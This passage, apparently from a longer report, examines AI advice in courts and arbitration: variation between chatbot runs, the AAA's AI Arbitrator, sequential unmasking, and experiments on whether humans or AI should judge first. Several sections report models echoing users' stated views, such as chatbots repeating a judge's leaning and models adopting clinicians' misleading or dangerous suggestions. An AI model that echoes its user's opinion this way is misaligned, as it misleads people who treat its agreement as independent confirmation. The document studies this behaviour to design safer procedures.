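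These percentages are higher than the rate at which two runs will disagree. A question with 19 answers for one side and one for the other counts as unstable, but two runs on it would disagree only about 10 per cent of the time. On a question that splits evenly, they would disagree half the time. GPT-4o's figure of 43 per cent therefore means that two runs would disagree on between about 4 and 22 per cent of all the questions. Newer models may be steadier, but the comparison of 2025 models as AI judges also found some variation between runs.

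To isolate the effect of a leaning, an experimenter first needs to measure this background variation. Suppose she gives a model 200 criminal files with a neutral prompt and records its verdicts. She then runs the files twice more, first with the same prompt and then with "I am inclined to convict" added. The invented results below show how many verdicts in each later run differ from the first.

| Second prompt | Changed to convict | Changed to acquit | Total changed |
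|---|---|---|---|
| Same neutral prompt | 6 | 6 | 12 (6%) |
| "I am inclined to convict" added | 36 | 6 | 42 (21%) |

Rerunning the neutral prompt changes 6 per cent of the answers and adding the leaning changes 21 per cent, so about 15 percentage points are due to the leaning. The direction of the changes supports this, because random variation should move about as many verdicts towards acquittal as towards conviction. With the leaning stated, 30 more verdicts change to conviction than to acquittal, which is also 15 per cent of the files.

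With 200 files, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 22 points, but with 20 files the same percentages would be compatible with no effect. The experimenter should also test a neutral sentence, such as "I have read the file twice", because any extra text might change some answers. Adding "I am inclined to acquit" would show whether the model follows the user's leaning in either direction or just becomes harsher when a prompt mentions conviction.

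A judge with a single case can't compare 200 files, but she can ask a chatbot a neutral version of her question 20 times, then a version that includes her opinion 20 times. If the chatbot recommends conviction 10 times in response to the neutral version and 18 times in response to the other, she has good reason to think her opinion affected the answers. Newsom's 30 runs correspond to the first half of this test.

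### Mistaking an echo for confirmation

Suppose a judge is 70 per cent sure that a defendant is guilty, and tells a chatbot that she is inclined to convict. Uninfluenced by her opinion, the chatbot would be right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors would be unrelated to hers. If it disregards her opinion and still concludes that the defendant is guilty, the odds of guilt rise from 7:3 to 28:3, so she should now be about 90 per cent sure.

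If the chatbot instead repeats the judge's view half the time and gives its own view the other half, it will agree with her in 90 per cent of the cases where she is right and 60 per cent of those where she is wrong. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that she is right by only 1.5. The table shows how sure she should be after each possible answer.

| How the chatbot responds to her opinion | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
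|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 90% | 37% |
| Repeats it half the time | 78% | 37% |
| Always repeats it | 70% | Never happens |

When the half-sycophantic chatbot agrees with a judge who takes it for an independent adviser, she will be 90 per cent sure when she should be 78 per cent sure. But its disagreement is as informative as an independent adviser's, because it disagrees only when it gives its own view. This wouldn't hold for a model that pushes back against confident users, as Claude Haiku sometimes did.

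A judge may not notice that a chatbot is echoing her leanings, because people seem to like agreeable advisers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who had talked to sycophantic models became more certain and more extreme in their views. They also trusted these models more and thought them less biased. Two judges on the same panel with opposite leanings could each consult a chatbot and get an answer that supports their own side.

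Asking a second chatbot, as Newsom did, helps less than it might appear to. Given how seldom GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched the court in the 500 appeals, they would have agreed with each other about half the time if their errors had been unrelated. They actually agreed 79 per cent of the time. When both models read the same tilted summary or the same stated opinion, their agreement partly repeats the slant they were given.

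Newsom published his prompts, so anyone who suspects that their wording shaped the answers can change it and run them again. The parties to most cases in which a judge uses AI can't do the same. If a judge consults a chatbot privately, the losing side can't find out whether she asked an open question or told it which answer she wanted.

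## AI-drafted arbitration awards reviewed by a human arbitrator

Parties to an arbitration hire a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, and agree to accept her ruling, called an award. The American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit that administers such cases, now lets the parties choose a process in which an AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. These parties know about the AI beforehand and can check part of its work, unlike people whose judge consults a chatbot in private.

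The AI Arbitrator opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the Association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. It handles only claims for money, and Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* describes its cases as low-value, without complex factual or legal issues. The Association's homepage, *The World’s Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*, now lists commercial disputes as well, but its product page still mentions only construction.

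### From filing to signed award

Suppose a subcontractor claims $20,000 that a builder withheld because the work finished late. He says the builder delayed him by closing the site for a week. The builder replies that the contract required written notice of any delay within seven days.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor pays $2,500 to file. The builder has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If it refuses and the contract calls for arbitration by the Association, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. If it agrees, the two sides take turns submitting arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the Association's roster, and a party can object to her for reasons such as bias.

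The rules and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page together show who produces and checks each document.

| Document | Who produces it | Who checks it | Do the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, evidence and legal authorities | Parties | The other side, in its reply | Yes |
| Summaries of claims, exhibits and law | AI | Parties | Yes |
| Case summary, timeline and key issues | AI | Parties, then arbitrator | Yes |
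| Analysis of each key issue | AI | Arbitrator | No |
| Draft award | AI | Arbitrator | No |
| Final award | Arbitrator | A court, on narrow grounds | Yes |

The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The American Arbitration Association advertises the result as "100% Human Judgment" and says that the AI doesn't decide cases on its own. The Association is more candid in its rules, where both parties consent to let the AI make "a preliminary decision in the case". The consent clause in the first version, *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), described the human as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" this decision. The Association added "revising as needed" in February 2026, although the arbitrator could already rewrite the draft.

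### What the parties can correct

The Association calls the parties "the first level of human oversight", and they are probably very good at catching factual mistakes. If the AI's summary dates a subcontractor's notice to 19 May when his email is dated 9 May, he will almost certainly spot the error, because the date could decide the case. He also knows which emails matter, so he can point out one that the summary omits. A judge who checks an AI draft against a long file has neither the same stake in the case nor the same knowledge of it. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that parties often feel an arbitrator hasn't understood their evidence or arguments, and reviewing the summary lets them find out whether the AI has.

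But an accurate summary of a persuasive argument is still persuasive. If the builder's lawyer wrote a much better brief, the subcontractor may find nothing to correct in the summary, and the AI may still favour the builder for the same reason Suttle and Lillis's AI judges favoured the stronger advocate.

The feedback stage also gives the parties another chance to influence the outcome. The AI's list of key issues might include "Did the subcontractor give written notice within seven days?" The subcontractor would do better with "Did the builder already know about the delay?", since the builder itself had closed the site. An experienced lawyer would ask for the second question, but a subcontractor without a lawyer might confirm the first because nothing in it is false. The arbitrator can edit the list and could add the missing question if she thought of it.

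A party who can afford repeated runs of the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator could also use it to rehearse arguments for the AI Arbitrator. The simulator, introduced in March 2026, gives one party a non-binding decision based on its own submission. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says the simulator uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, and the Association promotes it as a way to "prepare a winning strategy before filing". The Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that the two tools have different purposes, but this wouldn't stop a party from using one to prepare for the other.

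The parties can check the AI's work only before it reaches a conclusion. They can't comment on the draft award, although Lisa Renee Pomerantz, responding to the plan on a website for dispute resolution professionals (ACR-GNY (2025)), asked whether they would be able to, since their comments could help the arbitrator who reviews it. If the draft ignores an email in which the builder admits closing the site, the subcontractor will discover this only from the final award, when the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. By contrast, the losing side in a Los Angeles tentative ruling has a hearing where it can bring up the email.

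### What the arbitrator sees before she decides

The American Arbitration Association's January update, *AI Arbitrator* (2026), says the AI can organise and summarise all submissions "before the human arbitrator reviews them". The arbitrator therefore starts from the AI's account of the case. She then edits the key issues, reads and gives feedback on the AI's analysis of each one, and finally receives the draft award.

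This is better than handing her a finished draft. She has some control over the questions before the AI answers them, and commenting on each answer should make a weak step easier to notice. She could also read the whole file and make up her mind while editing the issues. But none of the published steps has her record a view before she sees the AI's analysis, so the analysis comes first unless she chooses otherwise. Mock judges who saw a wrong AI rating first became much less accurate, and an arbitrator who sees a reasoned analysis first could be misled in the same way.

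The arbitrator's own input can also bias the AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 mention an option to edit and regenerate an issue analysis, and an AI assistant that answers arbitrators' questions about the documents. If an arbitrator changes the analysis to say that a subcontractor's notice was invalid, or asks the assistant which documents show this, the output may reflect her view, so she shouldn't count it as independent support.

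The release notes also describe two software faults that could weaken an arbitrator's review. Before the July release, one fault let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award without completing the required feedback on key issues. The other, which the Association had not yet fixed, could make the case page wrongly show that the claimant had submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on the case page without opening the original documents might not notice the error.

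How much of the file the arbitrator reads is therefore crucial, but the rules set no minimum. They require her to act diligently and review the draft, but don't expressly require her to read the submissions first. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticizes the Association for publishing no firm guidance on how deeply the human must review the submissions or the award. The Association does have general guidance on AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, it requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment and check AI output against trusted sources. The Association also trains arbitrators to review AI analyses.

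Limited time and pay, however, discourage a thorough review. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for party feedback, and in that time the AI has to write the draft and the arbitrator has to review it. The $2,500 fee covers both the Association's administration and the arbitrator's pay. Even if she received all of it and charged $400 an hour, it would cover only about six hours of work. That may be enough for a short file, but perhaps not for hundreds of pages of invoices and site records.

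Pomerantz also raised this problem. She thought the human would have to read the documents to check that the AI had interpreted them properly, and she questioned how efficient that would be. If the arbitrator does all the work they would have done without AI, the only savings come from quicker drafting and better organised documents, but doing much less makes them less likely to catch an error.

### Claimed savings and missing results

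The Association mainly argues that many disputes cost too much to resolve. A subcontractor owed $20,000 may give up if arbitration would cost him a large part of that, so a cheaper process with a somewhat higher risk of error could still treat him more fairly than no process. The Association also argues that the AI works within a defined procedure, unlike a public chatbot, and that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the award. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) presents the tool as a meaningful response to users who have long asked for faster and more predictable arbitration.

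*From Skeptic to Steward* describes how Pipkin, an arbitrator on the Association's construction panel, came to trust the system after helping to test it in 2025. He was impressed that the developers acted on the testers' criticisms each week. His account is useful evidence that experienced arbitrators helped to shape the tool. But the Association published it, he gives no error rates, and he may think well of the tool partly because he helped to build it.

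The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports the opposing view that weighing evidence and judging a witness's credibility require human judgment that is hard to program. This is less of a problem in cases without live witnesses, though the arbitrator may still have to decide which of two conflicting emails to believe. It would become much more serious if the Association extended the tool to disputes that depend on testimony.

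The published figures don't settle the argument. The American Arbitration Association claims that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost 35 to 45 per cent less. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave similar figures in October 2025, before the system opened, so those must have come from testing. The Association has also said that the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a time saving of 40 to 50 per cent. It hasn't explained why this is higher than its other figure of 20 to 25 per cent.

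According to Quinn Emanuel, the AI Arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The July release notes mention duplicate emails after final awards, so arbitrators may have issued some by then, though the fault could also have turned up in testing. The Association has published no later count of cases or awards. It also has not published how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts, how often parties challenge the awards, or how accurate the drafts are.

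Knowing how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts would help, but it wouldn't show what share of the AI's mistakes they catch. Suppose they reverse its choice of winner in 6 per cent of cases. The AI might have been wrong only in those cases, or it might have been wrong in 20 per cent of cases, with the arbitrators missing more than two-thirds of its mistakes. To find out which, the Association could have other arbitrators decide a sample of closed cases from scratch.

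### What consent changes

Unlike a defendant given a risk score at a bail hearing, the builder and the subcontractor can each decline the AI Arbitrator. Their consent is a serious justification for using it, because the money is theirs and two companies may reasonably prefer a quick decision to a slightly more accurate one.

Suppose ordinary arbitration would cost the subcontractor $6,000 and the AI process would cost 40 per cent less, saving him $2,400. Suppose also that the AI process raises the chance of a wrong result from 10 to 15 per cent. Even if he is certain that he deserves to win, the extra risk costs him on average only 5 per cent of his $20,000 claim, or $1,000. The AI process is the better choice for him unless it raises the chance of a wrong result by more than 12 percentage points. For a $200,000 claim, the same extra risk would cost him $10,000, so the AI process would leave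 him worse off on average unless the savings grew too. Consent is therefore easiest to defend for the small claims that the Association started with.

These error rates are invented because the parties have no real ones to use. By choosing the process, the parties accept that they won't see the draft, so they have less reason to complain that they couldn't contest it. But their agreement doesn't make the draft accurate, and they also agreed to a human review, which they don't get if the arbitrator simply signs.

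In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The decision depended on whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose, according to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*. The arbitrator's error of law was not a reason to annul the award, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains. On that reasoning, parties who chose the AI Arbitrator could complain if the human failed to review the award, but not merely because an AI drafted it. Courts in the United States, where the Association mainly works, might decide differently.

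Proving such a failure would be hard. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without a glaring sign such as invented citations. The AI Arbitrator is supposed to consider only what the parties submit, so it may produce fewer of these signs, which would make undue reliance harder to detect. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or the Association's staff to testify. They can request copies of case documents, but the Association decides which are confidential, and its rules don't specify whether that includes the draft award.

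If a trial judge adopts an AI draft that misreads the law, the losing side can usually appeal. A US court can set aside an arbitration award for reasons such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, but generally not because she got the law or the facts wrong. The arbitrator's review is therefore normally the last check on whether the AI reached the right result. Arbitration is also confidential, so outsiders can't search the awards for mistakes.

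Parties who want to be able to reject the award can choose a non-binding one at the start, and in California this is the only option. The rules forbid them to cite a non-binding award as evidence in a later case, which should keep it from anchoring the next decision-maker. But until the July 2026 release, a fault made the filing page select a binding award by default, so someone who didn't notice could have given up most of their right to appeal. Users now have to select the type of award themselves.

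Consent will also mean less if the Association extends the tool to consumer and employment disputes, as it eventually expects to do, because people in those disputes have often agreed to arbitration by accepting a standard contract they had no chance to negotiate. Under the current rules, a worker who had agreed only to arbitration by the Association could still refuse the AI process and have an ordinary arbitrator. The rules are less clear about a contract that names the AI Arbitrator in advance. An employer that used such a contract might have handled dozens of similar cases and tested its arguments on the simulator, while the worker would be using the system for the first time.

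## Procedures that keep human and AI judgments separate until both are recorded

In the American Arbitration Association's scheme, the arbitrator reads the AI's analysis before she has to commit to her own view. Forensic laboratories and medical researchers have tried the opposite order, having experts write down a conclusion before they see information that might bias it. Their experience suggests that this protects the first conclusion, but whether it improves the final one depends largely on what happens when the expert and the AI disagree.

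### Examining the evidence before the suspect

In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as the source of a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings. After seeing Mayfield's clear prints, examiners went back to the blurred one and found details that matched. Investigators later blamed the error partly on this circular reasoning. The FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the blurred print to the clear one, at least partly in response to that criticism, according to *Biased and Biasing*.

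The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues turned this idea into a method called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the print from the crime scene by itself and writes down its distinctive features before she sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that she may still change her analysis afterwards, but the method restricts these changes and she should document them. Without the restriction, she could rewrite her first analysis to fit the suspect's print.

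An expanded version covers other kinds of expert judgment. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes it as having experts start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist would examine the body first, and a detective would watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements. By these criteria, a judge should see an AI determination last, because it is the AI's conclusion from evidence she can examine herself.

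*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* shows that seeing an AI's output first can bias people's judgments. Participants compared an unknown perpetrator's face with three candidates, each with a similarity score that supposedly came from face recognition software. The scores were random, but participants thought that candidates with higher scores looked more like the perpetrator. In this task, 74 per cent identified one of the candidates, all of whom were presumably innocent. Some would no doubt have picked someone without any scores, so that figure overstates the harm the scores did.

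Experiments like this are good evidence that early information biases people, but weaker evidence that sequential unmasking makes conclusions more accurate. Researchers would have to test that separately. The procedure is also harder to apply in court than in a fingerprint laboratory, because a judge can't record her impression of a witness as precisely as an examiner can mark the features of a print for a colleague to check.

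### Radiologists who diagnose before seeing the AI

The lead researcher of the Pennsylvania rearrest study later tested both orders on professionals. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and say which of 33 abnormalities each showed. Eleven of them saw the AI's estimates alongside the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses, clicked a button to reveal the estimates, and could then revise their answers. An abnormality counted as present if at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

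When the AI flagged an abnormality, the AI-first radiologists reported it 71 per cent of the time and the human-first radiologists 65 per cent. A sharper test compares abnormalities at or just above the AI's flagging threshold of 60 per cent confidence with those just below it. The two sets are almost equally likely to be real, so a sudden jump in reporting rates at the threshold must come mostly from the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the human-first group.

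The order made almost no difference for abnormalities that needed immediate care. The AI-first group reported 67 per cent of those the AI flagged, and the human-first group reported 65 per cent. For less urgent abnormalities, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have taken more care when a mistake could kill the animal. If judges do the same, the order might matter less in a murder trial than in a busy list of minor cases. However, the researchers thought of comparing urgent and less urgent abnormalities only after seeing the results.

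The AI-first group was 91 per cent accurate and the human-first group 90 per cent. This comparison is not very informative, because only 7 per cent of the possible abnormalities were present, so someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93 per cent. For abnormalities on which experts usually agree, the AI-first group scored 96 per cent and the human-first group 94 when the AI was right; when it was wrong, the AI-first group scored 62 per cent and the human-first group 66. These gaps are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, but Agudo and colleagues found the same pattern among mock judges.

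In the human-first groups, about a third of the mock judges who had been right about the case with a wrong AI rating abandoned their answer when they saw the rating, but the radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5 per cent of the answers on which the radiologists and the AI had disagreed.

Radiologists who recorded their own diagnosis first found the AI useful for only 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent in the AI-first group. When they reported something the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in the AI-first group. So recording a diagnosis first kept the radiologists independent, but many of them then made little use of the AI's advice.

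### Thinking first, by several methods

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment on finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Agudo and colleagues say it favours having people answer before they see the AI's answer. The experiment had 199 participants and used a simulated AI that explained its suggestions and was right 75 per cent of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and could then update their answer, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click to see it. The published results combine these three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they see the AI's answer, but it does not show that recording a judgment first works better than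 waiting or clicking.

| Correctly identified the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, making people think first recovered a bit less than half of the accuracy they had lost. It made no difference to overall accuracy, so these participants must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, the table implies that they scored about 67 per cent when it was right, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once.

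People also tended to prefer the designs that protected them least. A judge who dislikes a procedure may get around it, for instance by asking a chatbot at home before she records her own judgment.

### Doctors who told the AI what they thought

Later medical experiments disagree about the best order. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians did best when they received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, and worst with no AI. Those who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* likewise reports that clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

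A randomized trial with 70 doctors found a slight advantage for showing them the AI's analysis first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, describes how the doctors were given written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed for joint diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82, a difference that chance could explain. Without AI, doctors scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first doctors were ahead by 8.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant.

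One possible reason is that the human-first doctors had to paste their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently, but often seems not to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had gone first. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas adds less to them. In the trial's human-first order, therefore, only the doctor's judgment was independent.

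*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how clinicians' opinions affected AI diagnoses in 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published medical cases. An expert's opinion raised the chance that the model's list included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. A misleading opinion lowered that chance by 5.4 points on average, though it lowered GPT-4o's by 29.8 points and barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's.

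These averages are not a good reason for judges to share their views with the AI, even though it gains more from good opinions than it loses from bad ones. The expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score by copying it. A judge who is right learns nothing from having her own view copied, and when she is wrong and most needs the AI, sharing her view makes its answer worse.

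None of these experiments used judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find substantial gaps in research on how judges' responses to AI advice vary with the person and the setting. The medical results are still useful for designing a court procedure because they show which parts are likely to fail.

### A procedure for a court

Suppose a judge hears the robbery case with the "fairly sure" eyewitness without a jury. The court wants an AI's view but doesn't want the judge and the AI to bias each other. It could proceed as follows.

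1. Both sides agree on the question for the AI and the documents it will receive. A neutral question would state the standard of proof and ask whether the verdict should be guilty or not guilty. If the sides can't agree on the wording, the court uses both versions.
2. A clerk who doesn't advise the judge runs the AI several times, in a new chat each time. Half the runs put the prosecution's arguments first and half the defence's. The clerk leaves out the judge's opinion and any earlier decision in the case that isn't binding.
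3. The court stores the answers and the exact prompts as a sealed AI opinion, which nobody may read yet. If the verdict changes with the order or wording, the opinion records that the AI gave no stable answer.
4. The judge reads the file and records a provisional judgment. She gives her main reasons, including how she interpreted the eyewitness, and says how confident she is.
5. The court opens the AI opinion to the judge and both sides at the same time. The parties can comment on it.
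6. The judge may revise her judgment, but she has to say which evidence or legal point changed her mind. The court keeps every version.
7. If the provisional judgment and the AI opinion reached different verdicts, another judge decides the case.
8. The court regularly has other judges decide a sample of closed cases afresh, including cases in which the judge and the AI agreed.

The judge should work from the original file in step 4, because an AI summary could anchor her before she records her own judgment. The form for her provisional judgment should have no default answer. In the radiology experiment, every likelihood estimate started at zero and about three-quarters stayed there, so the researchers couldn't tell a deliberate zero from an untouched default.

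Asking a model the same question several times helps filter out unstable answers. Lopez and colleagues found that models repeated 32.1 per cent of the potentially fatal recommendations that a misguided clinician had suggested. Keeping only recommendations that recurred in more than half of 20 runs reduced this to 5.3 per cent. But repetition can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

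The second judge in step 7 should read the file and form her own view before she sees the two opinions, and the court should remove the labels that show which one the AI wrote. The AI that wrote the sealed opinion shouldn't settle the dispute. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a model that had to choose between its own earlier wrong answer and a physician's correct one kept its own about 70 per cent of the time.

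Sentences and damages need an extra rule, since the human and AI figures will almost never match exactly. A court could count a difference of more than, say, 20 per cent as a disagreement. It should set that threshold before anyone opens the AI opinion.

### How separation changes the number of errors

A calculation shows why the court should keep the two judgments apart. It assumes that each case has one correct verdict out of two, that the judge is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the AI in 15 per cent, and that their errors are unrelated. When they agree, their verdict stands. When they disagree, a second judge decides, and is right 80 per cent of the time whether the first judge or the AI made the mistake.

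In 1,000 cases, the judge and the AI will both be wrong in 30. The judge alone will be wrong in 170 and the AI alone in 120, so they will disagree in 290. The second judge gets 58 of these wrong. Together with the 30 shared errors, which nobody notices, that makes 88 wrong verdicts, or 8.8 per cent:

final error = shared error + (disagreement × second judge's error rate)

Suppose the judge sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in half the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, whether it is right or wrong. Or suppose the AI sees the judge's answer and adopts it half the time.

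| | Kept separate | Judge follows the AI | AI follows the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's error | 20% | 17.5% | 20% |
| AI's error | 15% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Disagreement | 29% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Shared error | 3% | 9% | 11.5% |
| Final error | 8.8% | 11.9% | 14.4% |

When the judge follows the AI, her own error rate falls from 20 to 17.5 per cent because the AI is more accurate than she is, but the final error rate rises from 8.8 to 11.9 per cent. The final rate rises because she no longer disagrees with the AI in half of the cases where only the AI is wrong, so those cases never reach the second judge. A court that measured only her accuracy would wrongly conclude that showing her the AI's answer first was an improvement.

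Agreement between judge and AI also becomes less reliable when one follows the other. If they judge separately, about 4 per cent of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. This rises to about 11 per cent if the judge follows the AI and 13 per cent if the AI follows the judge, although the parties would see the same reassuring agreement in all three situations.

The calculation also shows why step 7 depends on the provisional judgment. Suppose the judge records her view first, then adopts the AI's answer in half of the disagreements, and the court sends on only the cases where they still disagree. The final error rate is 11.9 per cent, the same as if she had seen the AI's answer at the start, so the record of her view would be useful only as evidence of what went wrong.

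Much of the benefit comes from having a second opinion, which could also come from a person. If the court replaced the AI with a human colleague who was wrong in 20 per cent of cases, independently of the judge, the final error rate would be 10.4 per cent. That is only slightly worse than with the AI, though a colleague costs far more than a language model.

### When the AI-first order would do better

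The ranking depends on how accurate the second judge is. In the 290 disputes where only one of the first judge and the AI is wrong, the AI is right 170 times, or about 59 per cent. If the second judge is right less often than that, the court would make fewer mistakes if the first judge followed the AI. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so 80 per cent accuracy may be optimistic for the second judge, but a careful judge should usually do better than 59 per cent.

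The AI-first order would also produce fewer errors if the judge were good at telling when to follow the AI. Following the AI when it is right avoids a 20 per cent chance of error by the second judge, but following it when it is wrong guarantees an error that the second judge would have corrected 80 per cent of the time. With the numbers above, these effects cancel out if the judge is about 2.8 times as likely to follow the AI when it is right as when it is wrong. If she followed it in 75 per cent of the disputes where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong, the final error rate would be about 8.2 per cent, slightly lower than if the judgments were kept separate.

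There's little reason to expect someone who sees the AI's judgment first to be as good at telling whether it is right. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments didn't rely on a tool more when it performed better. Physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* could tell good advice from bad, but did so better after making their own diagnosis.

Separation achieves less when the judge and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose their individual error rates are the same as before, but both are wrong in 10 per cent of cases, perhaps because both relied on a false police report. The final error rate is then 13 per cent with separation and 14 per cent if the judge follows the AI. Because the court would still miss most of the wrong verdicts, it also needs to examine some cases in which the judge and the AI agree.

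The ranking of the table's last two columns can also reverse. Having the AI follow the judge is worse in this example only because the judge makes more mistakes. If the AI were poor and the judge excellent, having the judge follow the AI would be worse.

### Careless judgments and stubborn ones

A judge who knows that an AI and perhaps a colleague will check her verdict may skim the file and type in her first guess. If this raised her error rate from 20 to 30 per cent, the final error rate would be 11.7 per cent, and the court would lose nearly all the benefit of keeping the two judgments separate.

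Requiring reasons should make carelessness harder. The court could also leave the AI opinion sealed in a random tenth of cases and treat the provisional judgment as final. The judge could then never count on the AI opinion to catch her mistakes, and the court would learn how good her unaided decisions were. The people who lost those cases might fairly complain that others got a second opinion.

The opposite worry is that a judge who has committed to a view will refuse to change her mind, as most of the radiologists did. In *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers who read other customers' reviews before seeing an AI summary often didn't revise their opinion at all. Confidence seems to strengthen this resistance. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people who had answered before seeing the AI's prediction, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra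 point on a five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with an even chance of switching would have about a 37 per cent chance if she were one point more confident.

Status may also matter. *The Devil's Advocate* argues that late advice draws attention to its contradiction with the expert's earlier judgment, which senior experts especially may find threatening. A judge who has already written two pages of reasons might well react the same way.

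A judge's refusal to revise does little harm if a second judge decides the cases where the first judge and the AI disagree. It may even help, because the first judge won't give up a correct answer to avoid an argument. Without a second judge, stubbornness is a much bigger problem. A judge who never revises is still wrong in 20 per cent of cases, so the court gains nothing from the AI's opinion. A court without the resources to review disagreements therefore has to choose between a judge who may ignore the AI and one who may follow it too readily.

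### Time and extra judges

Recording a judgment first may add little time. The radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each image in both groups. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI answered first, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Writing reasons would take a judge longer, but she normally has to write them anyway.

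Keeping the judgments separate produces more disagreements for a second judge to review. In the worked example, 290 cases in every 1,000 go to a second judge, compared with 145 if the first judge has seen the AI's answer. The extra 145 reviews prevent 31 wrong verdicts, or one for nearly every five reviews. That much extra work seems reasonable when someone faces a long prison sentence, but not in a dispute over a parking fine.

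It also wouldn't work well for bail. A Kentucky judge who decides by telephone could take a few seconds to state her decision before the officer reads out the risk level. But if the two conflicted, the defendant might spend a night in jail waiting for someone to settle the disagreement. The court could release him in the meantime if either the judge's decision or the risk level supported release, though that rule would be a policy choice about risk that is not part of either one.

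### Juries and the secrecy of their votes

The procedure works much less well for a jury. Jurors could write down their votes before hearing the AI's conclusion, but the court would have to read those votes to check for disagreement with the AI. Even announcing a disagreement would reveal which way the jury was leaning, because parties who knew that the AI favoured conviction would know that the jury leaned towards acquittal.

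A second judge couldn't settle the dispute either, because a defendant with a right to a jury's verdict would get a judge's instead. Sending the jury back to reconsider would pressure jurors to agree with the AI. It would also expose all twelve to the same mistake if the AI was wrong.

A court could instead keep the AI opinion from the jury and open it only after a guilty verdict. The verdict is public by then, so comparing it with the AI opinion reveals nothing about the deliberations. If the AI opinion supported acquittal, the defence could search its reasons for grounds of appeal. The appeal court would still have to decide those grounds on the evidence, because a disagreement with an AI doesn't show that the jury was wrong. This procedure wouldn't correct wrong acquittals, but American prosecutors can seldom challenge those anyway.

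### What the parties may see

Parties should be able to answer an AI opinion that might affect their case, but if they read it before the judge has decided, the side it favours will quote it to her. Releasing the opinion to everyone at the same time, after she has decided, avoids this. The parties can still help choose what the AI receives, much as parties to an AI-led arbitration can correct the AI's summary of the case.

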